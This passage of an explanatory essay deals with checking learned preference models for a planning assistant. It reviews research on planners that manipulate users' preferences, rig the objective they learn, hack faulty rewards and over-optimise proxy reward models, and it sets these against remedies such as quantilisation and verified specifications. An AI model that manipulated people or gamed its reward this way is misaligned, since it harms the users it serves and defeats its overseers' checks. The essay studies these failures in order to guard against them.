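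Adding one line to the prompt to remind each simulated citizen of its starting position greatly reduced the changes. The developers could therefore make a simulated Ruth look fickle or steadfast by editing that line, and they could not learn from either version which she is. Jang and colleagues also built simulated citizens from the records of 498 real people surveyed for a 2017 public consultation on two nuclear reactors. The simulated citizens did not reproduce the real panel's initial opinions or how those opinions changed.

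*Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents* (2025) compares discussions simulated with language models to the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a formula in which people move gradually towards the opinions around them while keeping some attachment to their original view. The language models' opinions tended to change more abruptly than the formula predicts. The comparison doesn't include real people, so it doesn't show which is more realistic.

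### A test for a given horizon

Suppose the developers want to let the assistant plan two years ahead. A convincing test would go roughly as follows:

1. Decide how large an error in the predicted scores would be enough to change which plan the assistant picks.
2. Freeze the model and run it forward for two years, feeding its own predictions back in at each step. Give it no later answers.
3. Ask the same people the same questions after one week and after 1, 3, 6, 12 and 24 months. Repeat some questions within a few days each time to measure the noise.
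4. Compare the model's errors with those of two simple forecasts, one that everyone will give their previous answer again and one that everyone will give the average answer.
5. Look separately at people who have had a new job, a baby or an illness, and check whether the model predicted who would return to their old preferences.
6. Let the assistant act for a randomly chosen half of the people, because its bookings are also pushes and may change what they want.

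The model is stable enough for two years if, after allowing for noise, its errors stay within the limit at every date, both for the people whose lives changed and for those the assistant planned for. It should also beat the two simple forecasts, since otherwise the developers could just use one of those. Passing would not show that the model is stable for a third year, because two models can stay close for a long time and still settle far apart.

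Nobody appears to have run the whole test. Ziems and colleagues come closest, because they predict the same people's answers years later. But their models predict the 2019 answers in a single step from the real answers in earlier waves, and no planner was influencing those people's lives in between. Researchers could run part of the test on the same survey by hiding everything after 1994, having a model predict the answers for 2001, and feeding those predictions back in to predict 2011 and 2019. This would show whether errors level off or keep growing over 25 years, but not what happens when an assistant makes some of the decisions.

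In the meantime, the developers can limit how far ahead the assistant relies on its predictions of Ruth's preferences. They can check a forecast of a few weeks, which is enough for a gym membership she can cancel every month, but they can't yet check the longer forecast needed for the two-year contract.

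## What should be validated if people's preferences change?

Suppose the developers could forecast Ruth's preferences perfectly. She currently prefers keeping her Tuesday evenings free to joining a choir. If the assistant enrols her anyway, she will love the choir by December. If it doesn't, she will go on preferring free evenings and never miss the singing. The forecast covers both cases, but what the assistant should do depends on whether the objective should use the preferences she has now or the ones she would acquire.

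### A reward function that can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give this problem a formal model, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process. It has five parts:

- a set of states s
- a set of cognitive states θ, which include whatever affects how the person evaluates things, such as preferences, beliefs and moods
- a set of actions a
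- a transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a leads to the state s′ and the cognitive state θ′
- a reward function R_θ(s, a, s′) for each θ

In an assistance game, θ represents a fixed goal. Here θ can change from one step to the next, and the system's own actions can change it.

In one of their examples, a system can either show a man conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing him the theories makes him a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, and leaving him alone returns him to his natural state. Nothing else in the world changes, so the rewards depend only on θ and the action:

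| His cognitive state | Reward for leaving him alone | Reward for showing him the theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Each row also applies to steps when he is in the other state. For example, in his natural state he wants the system never to show him the theories, even after he comes to believe them.

Suppose he starts in his natural state and the system plans three steps. If it leaves him alone, he gives each step a reward of 10, for a total of 30. If it shows him the theories every time, he gives the first step −100 and the next two 100 each, for a total of 100. A planner that maximises the sum of the rewards he would give at each step therefore turns him into a conspiracy theorist. With only two steps, the totals would be 20 and 0, so the planner would leave him alone.

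Carroll and colleagues call a process normatively ambiguous if no policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have. Adding θ to the state doesn't remove the ambiguity, because the developers still have to decide which θ to use to score each step.

### Eight candidate objectives

They compare eight ways of deciding:

| Objective | What scores each step | In the example | Main fault |
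|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | His reward function at that step | Shows the theories | Rewards making him easier to please |
| Final | The reward function he ends up with | Shows the theories | Ignores all his earlier objections |
| Initial | The reward function he starts with | Leaves him alone | Can lock in his starting views |
| Natural shifts | The reward function he would have had by then without the system | Leaves him alone | Gives up on helping him develop better preferences than he would have alone |
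| Constrained real-time | His reward function at that step, but the system may not alter how θ develops | Leaves him alone | Often allows little except doing nothing |
| Myopic | His current reward function, looking one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Misses delayed harm and plans poorly |
| Privileged | One reward function that the developers consider correct | Depends on their choice | Somebody has to justify the choice |
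| ParetoUD | Every reward function he could have, each of which must rate the plan at least as highly as doing nothing | Leaves him alone | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

(If several plans pass the ParetoUD test, it chooses one that no other passing plan can improve on for one reward function without being worse for another.)

Some existing systems optimise something close to the first three objectives. Recommender systems trained on clicks over a long period come close to the real-time objective. Chatbot training resembles the final objective, since raters judge a reply after reading it, by which time it may have flattered or misled them. Developers who train a reward model once and then optimise its reward over long conversations use something like the initial objective.

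A planner with the initial objective can change a person's preferences as a side effect, although this objective looks safest because the planner gains nothing from the change itself. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. Once he is a poet, he hates it. A planner with the initial objective pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, although by then he rates every step at −10. A planner with the natural-shifts objective does the same, because without the system he would have kept his ambition.

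Shortening the planner's horizon removes some kinds of influence but makes the planner ignore the later harm from others. A one-step planner shows users clickbait because it gets the most clicks now, even if they later lose trust in the recommendations. A planner that looks further ahead can avoid this, but it also has time to gain reward by changing people's preferences. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a case with two reward functions and a change that can't be reversed. If the average reward available after the change is higher than the best available without it, a planner with the real-time objective will cause the change whenever its horizon is long enough.

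The real-time objective has another problem if the scores come from comparisons, because Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero. If we subtract 50 from both of the conspiracy theorist's rewards, they become −150 and 50, and they fit his comparisons equally well. But showing him the theories now totals −100 + 50 + 50 = 0 over three steps, less than the 30 for leaving him alone, so the planner's decision reverses. The ParetoUD test doesn't have this problem, because it compares plans only within each reward function.

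### The same numbers, opposite judgements

Carroll and colleagues also give another example with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While she is tired, she rates a nudge −100. Once exercise has energised her, she rates nudges 100 and wants them even when she is tired.

Many people would side with the energised Diana, but few with the conspiracy theorist. The two cases have the same table of rewards and the same transitions, so no formula that uses only these can match both judgements.

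One objection is that the model leaves out what makes the cases different, such as whether the person changed through exercise or through false claims. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller description might distinguish the cases, but they doubt that developers could include everything relevant in an open-ended setting. The objection still suggests that Ruth's developers need more than a forecast of what she will want. They also need a record of how the assistant would change her preferences, including what it would tell her and whether she could refuse.

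### Steering what the system learns

A planner that keeps learning its objective while it acts can also gain by choosing what evidence it sees, without changing Ruth. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who can ask either parent which career to pursue. The same numbers apply to Ruth's assistant.

Suppose Ruth says on Friday nights that she wants to go out more, and on Monday mornings that she wants more quiet evenings. The assistant's model correctly predicts both answers. The assistant will ask her once and adopt whatever she says as its objective. It can score 10 if the objective is going out, because dinners are easy to book, but only 1 if the objective is quiet evenings, because those are hard to protect. Asking on Friday interrupts her dinner, which lowers the score by 1 under either objective.

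| | Score if the objective is going out | Score if the objective is quiet | Objective it learns | Score it receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask on Friday | 9 | 0 | Going out | 9 |
| Ask on Monday | 10 | 1 | Quiet | 1 |

The assistant asks on Friday, although asking on Monday would have been better under both objectives. It gives up a point to get the objective that is easier to satisfy.

Armstrong and colleagues define a learning process by the probability P(R | h) that it gives each reward function R after a complete history h of actions and observations. They then define two properties:

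- A process is *unriggable* if the average reward function it will learn, with each R weighted by its probability, is the same whatever policy the planner follows.
- A process is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on which environment μ the planner is in, so that its actions can reveal the answer but not affect it. In symbols, P(R | h) is the sum of P(R | μ) × P(μ | h) over all possible environments.

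If Ruth would give the same answer on both days and the assistant doesn't know what it is, the process is uninfluenceable. If each day's answer is an independent coin toss, the process is unriggable, because she says "going out" half the time whichever day the assistant asks. But it isn't uninfluenceable, because in some weeks the two answers differ and the assistant's choice of day determines which objective it gets.

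Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because the planner's belief, averaged over everything it might observe, equals the belief it started with. Not every unriggable process is uninfluenceable, but for any unriggable process, Armstrong and colleagues can construct an uninfluenceable one with the same average reward function after every history, and therefore the same best policies. They may have to enlarge the set of possible environments to do this.

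An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can press a switch so that it earns the reward if the other side wins instead. Pressing the switch leaves a 50% chance that the reward will be for a white win, so the process is unriggable. The agent still presses it, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

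A planner may also avoid learning about preferences. In a small simulation, both parents would have told the agent to become a doctor. Until it asked, its objective gave equal weight to banking and medicine, so it collected the banker's money without asking. This scored 4.9 under its own objective, but −0.1 under the reward function the parents would have given it. But in an assistance game, an assistant that can predict Ruth's answer already counts the prediction as evidence about θ, so it gains nothing by avoiding the question.

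Armstrong and colleagues' remedy is to use the answer the person would have given under a fixed default policy. For Ruth, this could be her answer if the assistant had asked on Monday as scheduled. The assistant then gains nothing by asking on Friday, unless doing so helps it predict Monday's answer. In a version of the simulation where the parents' answers were independent and the mother's counted as correct, an agent with this remedy earned 5.0 on average. An ordinary agent asked the father, who was closer, and earned 2.45. But the remedy requires developers to settle the default in advance. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, and this applies to letting Ruth correct the objective every Friday.

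Developers can test for rigging by randomly assigning similar users to assistants that ask about their preferences at different times or in different ways. If the average learned objective differs between the groups, the process is riggable. The process may still be influenceable even if the averages match, as in the coin-toss case.

### Estimating the change before deployment

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) made an early attempt to measure a system's influence before releasing it. They trained a model on records of what a recommender had shown users and what those users chose. The model inferred each user's preferences and predicted how they would change under a new recommender.

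The researchers judged whether a change was suspicious using two reference points, the user's initial preferences and the preferences the user would have developed with random recommendations, which they called "natural" shifts. They scored the items users chose according to the users' current preferences and according to each reference point. The results below come from simulated users whose true preferences the researchers knew.

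| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans over a long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans over a long horizon for all three scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by changing users' preferences to ones that were easier to satisfy. Users' eventual choices had slightly negative value when judged by their initial preferences. Adding the other two scores to the objective prevented most of this and reduced engagement by about 30%.

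In practice, developers would have to rely on the learned model both to train the recommender and to evaluate it. The learned model still ranked the recommenders correctly, but it estimated the harmful one's total across the three scores at 7.17, more than twice the true total of 3.36. For the recommender trained on all three scores, the estimate was 15.15, close to the true 15.52. The estimate was therefore least reliable for the harmful recommender, where a validator would most need it to be accurate. Carroll and colleagues also point out that they designed the simulation so that manipulating users would be rewarded.

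### Experiments with real users

*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) tested a random recommender on an Indian video app similar to TikTok. About 2 million users got random posts instead of a personalised feed, while another 6 million kept the personalised feed. Over a month, the random feed reduced time on the app by 35% and the number of toxic posts viewed by 27%. But users with the random feed became 18% more likely to share a toxic post when they saw one. A later survey found no detectable difference in political attitudes between the two groups, and it was precise enough to rule out a difference of five percentage points.

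This is evidence against large, quick changes in what people want, at least when someone removes personalisation. It can't show whether years of personalised feeds had already formed those tastes. The random feed also wasn't a neutral baseline. Users who had seen the fewest toxic posts now saw about 13 a month instead of 10, and the most affected users moved to other apps. So the "natural" preferences in the simulation are better described as preferences under a different influence. Ruth's developers could get a more meaningful baseline from similar people who have no assistant.

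A change in behaviour can also come from the model rather than the person. Luo (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign on a short-video platform that reminded people to sleep. Late-night use rose by 14.75%, and the effects lasted for weeks after the experiment. Luo attributes this to the recommender learning from the campaign data that demand for the promoted content was high, and changing what it showed people. If so, users' tastes may not have changed. To separate the two causes, developers could stop the model from updating for a random half of the users and see whether the effect remains.

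### Are preferences the right target?

The case for using preferences is that Ruth has the best claim to decide how she lives, and any other standard lets somebody overrule her. Her preferences also give the developers something to test predictions against. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls this approach preferentist and argues that most current methods assume it. Its supporters can accept that preferences change, as long as they say which preferences count. A validator would need the long-term test described earlier, which follows people's preferences with and without the assistant, and should also ask Ruth which changes she would welcome. She might not want to join a choir now but might be happy to become someone who does.

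One objection is that there may be no stored preference to measure. According to the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, people often construct preferences when someone asks for them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues build on this view and describe a decision in three stages. Ruth first evaluates the choir by separate standards, such as friendship, music and rest. She weighs these against each other if she can, then decides. The weights may depend on the context, and sometimes she may have no overall ranking.

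A validator can test both possibilities. To measure how much the question shapes the answer, the developers could randomly vary the question's wording and timing, and check whether answers vary more than when they repeat the same question. Retests with identical wording can't detect this influence, so the consistency that surveys find doesn't refute Lichtenstein and Slovic.

One way to look for a missing ranking is to add a small bonus to one of the options. Suppose Ruth chooses the choir over free Tuesdays half the time, and the choir with a concert ticket over the choir alone 95% of the time. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the ticket is worth about 3 points, so she should also choose the choir with the ticket over free Tuesdays 95% of the time. If she still chooses it only half the time, no single score fits her choices, and a planner that uses one is making a trade-off that she hasn't made.

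Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would keep learned reward functions for narrow tasks in which people are willing to make such trade-offs. They want a general assistant to instead meet standards for a good assistant that the people it affects have agreed on. For Ruth's assistant, one standard might be that it never times a question to get a particular answer. The developers would have to check how often the assistant breaks the standards, whether different judges agree on what counts as a breach, and whether Ruth and the people around her accept the standards.

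A preferentist could reply that many weekly plans comply with the rules, so the assistant still needs Ruth's preferences to choose among them, and that developers can add rules to an objective as constraints. This is largely right, and it makes the two views closer in practice than they sound. They still differ if Ruth no longer minds being steered because the assistant has spent a year steering her. An objective based on her current preferences would permit more steering, but the standard for a good assistant would not.

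Another view is that the objective should follow the choices people make after reflection. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour giving more weight to decisions that someone has thought about for longer. In 2004, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a more ambitious version, based on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone can reach such a state of mind. If nobody can, developers couldn't check a model's predictions about it.

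They can check the effect of modest reflection by giving people in Ruth's position good information and a week to think, and randomly varying whether each person hears the case for or against the choir first. If the two groups end up making similar choices, the outcome of reflection doesn't depend much on the order. If their choices stay far apart, the planner could get either result by choosing the order, so the assistant shouldn't present the arguments.

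Going to one rehearsal would inform Ruth better than any argument, but it might also change her preferences. The developers should therefore record what she wants before she goes, including whether she is willing to have her mind changed.

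## How hard may a planner optimise an objective that has passed its checks?

Suppose Ruth's preference model passes every check while the assistant chooses the best of 100 candidate weeks. The developers then speed up the search, and the assistant chooses the best of a million. The objective is the same, but the winning week is now likely to be much stranger, and nobody has checked how the model scores weeks like it. Approval of an objective should therefore specify the strongest search it covers.

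One measure of how hard a planner optimises is the KL divergence between its choices and those of the policy it started from. If the planner picks the best of n candidates, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 3.6 for 100 candidates and 12.8 for a million.

### True reward rises, then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens to the true reward as this distance grows. Human judgements were too expensive, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the human and counted its scores as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on its comparisons and optimised a language model against them. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the gain in true reward:

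Best of n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the size of the learned reward model and on its training data. The gain peaks at d = α/2β in the first formula and at d = e^(α/β − 1) in the second. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the best-of-n formula would give:

| Candidates | KL divergence | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 147 | 4 | 1.00 |
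| 22,000 | 9 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 16 | 0 |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Ordinary noise can't explain the fall in the measured curves. If the true values and the model's errors are independent and both follow a bell curve, the expected true gain is a fixed fraction of the predicted gain. With equal variances the fraction is a half, so a week that scores 2 points above average can be expected to be worth 1 point above average. The gain is smaller than predicted, but weeks with higher scores are still better on average. The fall must come from errors of another kind, such as large overestimates of unusual answers.

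The KL divergence can't be used to compare different planners, so a limit measured with one search method doesn't apply to another. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed a much larger divergence than best-of-n to reach its peak. They also warn that a small but well-targeted change could alter a policy's behaviour a lot.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second formula also fits methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The paper used GPT-4's judgments in place of the true reward.

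### What newer models show

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained language models to write stories, using other language models as judges. Some judges gave only a verdict, while others wrote out their reasoning first. A larger judge, trained on readers' votes, gave the verdicts that were treated as true. At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the larger judge more often on a fixed test set than the verdict-only judges did. But in seven of eight comparisons, training with the verdict-only judges produced a story-writing model with a higher peak rating.

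Which judge produces the better writer can depend on how long the writer is trained. In one case, training had raised the accuracy of reasoning judges from about 60% to 83%. A writer trained by one of these judges peaked at 803 points on the Elo scale, a rating system best known from chess, but then fell to 501. By then, a writer trained by the original, much less accurate judge had 542, although a developer who stopped at the peak would have preferred the more accurate judge.

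The ranking of the two kinds of judge is less certain than the fall. When Raychev and colleagues asked a different language model to compare 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the story from the verdict-only judges' writer in only 42. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated version of such a writer opened with the same line. The large judge may therefore have had a weakness of its own that human readers would have noticed.

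How far a planner can safely go also depends on how much preference data there is. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that the gain in true reward is at most

σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true values, K the KL divergence, M the number of comparisons, and p the share of options available on a given occasion. M comparisons involve at most 2M weeks, of which about 2pM will be available to Ruth on any one Sunday. The proof assumes that comparisons give no information about weeks outside the data, so the planner can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM.

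Suppose one week in ten is open to her. With 10,000 comparisons, the gain can't exceed 3.9σ, and a divergence above 7.6 doesn't raise that limit. With a million comparisons, the limit is 4.9σ, and a divergence above 12.2 doesn't raise it. In best-of-n, a hundred times as much data supports about a hundred times as many candidates, roughly 540,000 instead of 5,400, but raises the limit on the gain by only a quarter.

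Experiments with a 70-billion-parameter model as the true judge showed similarly slow growth in the peak gain. For the smallest reward model, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, compared with 99.0% for ln M and 57% for M itself. The data do not clearly distinguish the first two, but both imply rapidly diminishing returns. Aouad and colleagues used no human judgements and did not train any policies against the reward models.

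Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider a planner with no limit at all. They call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold v, which can be no higher than what a policy that knows nothing about the world or the objective would achieve. To stay above v, the learned objective must contain at least this much information about the true one:

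D(v, u) / p

Here u is roughly the value of fully optimising an arbitrary objective, D is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities v and u, and p is the highest average chance that a capable planner could bring about any one outcome by trying. With v = 0.5, u = 0.01 and p = 0.000001, the requirement is 2.3 million bits. A comparison supplies at most one bit, so Ruth would need at least 2.3 million comparisons.

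This result assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the others. Marklund and colleagues also analyse outcomes that fall into groups of equal value, and argue that the requirement stays huge because similar outcomes tend to be about equally attainable. Their argument seems doubtful for Ruth. Any particular week may be nearly impossible to arrange, but some restful week is usually possible. If p were 0.5 for such a group, the requirement would be about 5 bits. The argument is more worrying for planners whose options don't fall into a few familiar groups.

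They also prove what they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, however little information the designer provides, optimising some learned objective by some limited amount beats the uninformed policy. The proof doesn't show how to find the right amount.

### Staying close to a tested policy

Besides using the KL penalty described earlier, developers can cap the planner's KL divergence from a tested policy at K. If true values lie between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality guarantees that the average value falls by at most √(K/2) compared with the tested policy. With K = 0.02, the average can fall by at most 0.1, but it can also rise by at most 0.1. Choosing the better of two candidates sampled from the tested policy already gives a divergence of 0.19, which allows a loss of up to 0.31. Once K reaches 2, the guarantee is no longer useful because the bound is at least 1, the largest possible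 loss.

The limit also gives little protection against rare disasters. With K = 1, a planner can raise the chance of such a disaster from one in a million to 9.5%.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked much like stopping training early. The true reward depended on how far the policy had moved, whatever the size of the penalty. A penalty can prevent harm, but it can also limit the gains from a good objective. Raychev and colleagues found that weakening their penalty from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the writer's peak true rating from 357 to 1,122. They do not claim to have found a safe distance for the policy to move.

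### Quantilisation

A quantiliser ranks the plans that a tested policy might propose and picks one at random from the top share q, rather than choosing the highest-scoring plan. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the problem with choosing the highest-scoring plan using the example of a maximiser built to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash.

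The guarantee follows from the fact that no plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the tested policy. If D(x) is the original probability of plan x and c(x) is the harm it does, then

expected harm ≤ (1/q) × sum of D(x)c(x)

Sampling from the top 1% therefore multiplies expected harm by at most 100. Suppose the tested policy sends a disastrous message in one week out of 10,000. The quantiliser would do so in at most one week out of 100, which could still mean a 41% chance of at least one such message over a year. Sampling from the top 10% lowers the limit to one week in 1,000, or about a 5% chance over a year.

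This limit restricts the risk of rare events much more tightly than a KL penalty does. A quantiliser that samples from the top 37% also has a KL divergence of 1, but it can raise a one-in-a-million risk to at most 2.7 in a million.

The size of an error doesn't matter either, because a quantiliser uses only the ranking. In the example with ordinary, crowded and sleepless weeks, the sleepless ones made up 0.1% of the data. Sampling from the top 1% picks a sleepless week 10% of the time and gives an average value of 0.90. Sampling from the top 10% lowers that to 1% of the time and raises the average to 0.99. Raising the sleepless week's score from 1.01 to 2 changes neither result, but the same change made the planner with a KL penalty choose a sleepless week 97% of the time.

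The planner gives up the very best plans. If scores are accurate and follow a bell curve, the top 1% average 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of a million averages 4.9. The method also needs a tested policy that does little harm, such as the way a careful human assistant would arrange Ruth's week. The developers must apply the method to whole weeks, because if the assistant samples from the top 1% separately for each of seven days, the factor could be as large as 100⁷, or 10¹⁴.

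### Pessimism about uncertain scores

Another option is to train several preference models and give each plan the lowest score that any of them assigns. Call this score L(x) and the true value R(x). If L never exceeds R, then the chosen plan x̂ and the truly best plan x⋆ satisfy

R(x̂) ≥ L(x̂) ≥ L(x⋆)

so the regret is at most R(x⋆) − L(x⋆). An overestimate of a strange week by some of the models does no harm, because another model's lower score counts. The only loss comes from underestimating the best plan. Aouad and colleagues cite a theorem by Zhu and others (2023), in which a policy trained on the most probable scores can fail while a pessimistic one succeeds, provided that the data have enough coverage.

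The drawback is that the planner avoids anything unfamiliar. If three models score the choir at 3, 2 and −1, the planner will never book a rehearsal, even if Ruth would love it.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) recommends estimating uncertainty, often with an ensemble of reward models, as a practical remedy for overoptimisation. But an ensemble guarantees protection only if every bad plan gets a low score from at least one member. If each of five models independently overrates a given strange week 20% of the time, all five overrate it 0.03% of the time. A search through 10,000 strange weeks would still find about three that all five overrate.

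The models in an ensemble are unlikely to make independent errors, because they usually learn from the same answers and share the same assumptions. Eisenstein and others (2023) similarly concluded that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

### A bound on regret from the posterior

Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how to calculate how bad a policy might be, given what the developers know about someone's values. The developers draw reward functions from the posterior distribution, calculate the policy's regret under each and look at the largest regrets. For example, if they draw 59 reward functions and take the largest regret, they can be 95% confident that the posterior probability of a larger regret is at most 5%.

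More observations can greatly reduce the upper bound on the assistant's regret. After Ruth had accepted three invitations out of four, the assistant was 88% sure that she preferred an evening out by 1 point. If it booked one, its expected regret would be only 0.12, but the 95% upper bound on its regret would be 1. After eight acceptances out of ten, it would be 99.8% sure and the bound would fall to 0. The developers could require a bound that low before the assistant books anything without asking.

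Each sampled reward function requires solving another planning problem, because regret depends on the best policy for that function. The bound also depends on the human model, so the result of zero would give no reassurance if Ruth had accepted out of embarrassment and the developers hadn't allowed for that.

### Planning only where the world model is reliable

A planner can also use its world model only for predictions that are likely to be accurate, and otherwise rely on what it has learned from real experience. *Bounding-Box Inference for Error-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, Shao and colleagues, 2024) studies how to identify those predictions. Agreement among the members of an ensemble is an unreliable test, because more training makes them agree, and if the model is misspecified, they may agree on wrong predictions.

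In one test problem, an agent walks down a corridor and wins a prize if it arrives when a status light is at full brightness. The light follows a fixed pattern, but the world model doesn't store enough history to predict it. Two other lights come on together when the agent wins. The model predicts each one separately, with a one-in-three chance, so it predicts a win only one time in nine. Agents that relied on this model never learned to get the prize, even when they simulated only a single step, so shortening the horizon doesn't remove the need to know where the model fails.

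Measuring the variance of the predicted returns can help, but it can also mislead. With ten prize lights instead of two, the model gives a win a probability of one in 59,049. Its predictions then vary very little, so it looks almost certain, although it represents the corridor no better than before. Talvitie and colleagues instead calculate the range between the lowest and highest returns that are possible under the model, however improbable. They found that this supports planning reliably. It also makes planning more cautious, because a wide range can include extremes that would never happen. The method can't detect a danger that the model rules out, and it doesn't test whether the rewards are right.

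### Screening what the planner learns from

The limits above apply to an objective that stays fixed. A system that goes on learning can also pick up a bad objective from new experience, for example by discovering that a faulty sensor pays a large reward. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, use the current objective to screen such experience. When a reward differs noticeably from the prediction:

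1. The system makes two copies of itself and trains one with the new experience and one without it.
2. It predicts how each copy would behave and scores both with its current estimate of long-term reward.
3. It keeps the experience only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well.

In one test, an agent should push a box upwards, but a button at the bottom gives it 5 points per press. The agent forecasts that learning from this reward would lead it to push the box downwards, so it discards the experience. Across four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, the method performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward, while ordinary agents learned to exploit the faults in the reward.

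If the current estimate is always within ε of the true return, the method never accepts experience that would lower the true return by more than 2ε, and never rejects experience that would raise it by more than 2ε. Each check adds computing time because it requires two extra rounds of training. The method also needs initial data without reward hacking, from which the system can learn what normal rewards look like.

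In another task, a bucket makes every tomato plant look watered. The method worked only when Opryshko and colleagues gave it a world model that tracked which plants were actually watered. The same rule could also preserve an existing mistake. If the model of Ruth's preferences overrates dinners, experience that would teach the assistant to book fewer will look harmful by the current scores, and the assistant may discard it. Her corrections should therefore bypass the screen.

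### When to check again

A more powerful planner needs a new check, even if its objective hasn't changed. This includes a planner that considers more candidates, looks further ahead or uses a different search method. The evidence on larger policies is mixed. Gao and colleagues compared two sizes and found that the true reward peaked at almost the same divergence for both. With Raychev and colleagues' reasoning judges, a policy with 8 billion parameters peaked at around step 130, one with 4 billion at around step 320, and the two smallest near the end of training, at around step 460. Developers who chose when to stop by testing only the small policies would have trained the largest one well past its peak.

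The objective also needs a new check when the planner moves to a new domain, because the old check may not cover the plans that are now possible. If the assistant gains access to Ruth's bank account, it can make mistakes that no calendar test covers.

An updated preference model needs to be checked again, even if the update improved its accuracy. In one of Raychev and colleagues' experiments, training with a judge that was 79.2% accurate produced a better writer than training with a later version that was 82.3% accurate. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), repeatedly retraining reward models on new feedback can slow overoptimisation, but each round helps less. An updated world model also needs new checks, because it changes which weeks look possible.

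For each check, the developers could let Ruth preview and rate the winning weeks while they raise the number of candidates in stages. They would stop when her ratings level off, even if the model's scores are still rising. If her ratings have a standard deviation of 1, the developers need about 128 ratings at each stage for a fall of 0.25 in her average rating to be twice its standard error. They would probably have to pool the ratings of many users and set a cautious limit for each user.

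### Doing without a learned objective

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and others, 2024) proposes that a system should carry out a plan only after a verifier has proved that the plan meets a safety specification, or that the chance of breaking it is below some limit. Developers would write the specification, which describes the effects the system is allowed to have, and build a world model that predicts the effects of its actions.

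The case for this is that a specification can be much narrower than a model of everything somebody wants. Ruth's might require at least seven hours for sleep every night, enough travel time between appointments, a spending limit of £200, and her confirmation before sending any message she can't take back. She can read these rules and correct them. The verifier would reject the sleepless week however highly a preference model scored it, and searching harder wouldn't help the planner get around the proof.

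Somebody still has to validate the specification and the world model. A plan can meet a requirement to leave seven hours for sleep but make Ruth too anxious to sleep. Other requirements, such as not manipulating her, are hard to write down precisely. If the verifier proves that the risk is below one in a million according to the world model, but the world model has a 1% chance of being wrong in a way that matters, the developers can guarantee only that the overall risk is below about 1%.

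Supporters can reply that this still leaves a smaller problem. The developers can check predicted travel times and spending against measurements, which they can't do for the value of a week, and they can make the world model cautious where they are unsure. This is a good reply for harms that people can describe in advance. But the verifier, like a run-time monitor, would accept a week of unwanted dinners. Something also has to choose among the thousands of weeks the verifier would accept. If a learned preference model makes that choice, its mistakes can do less damage, but the developers still have to decide how hard to optimise it.
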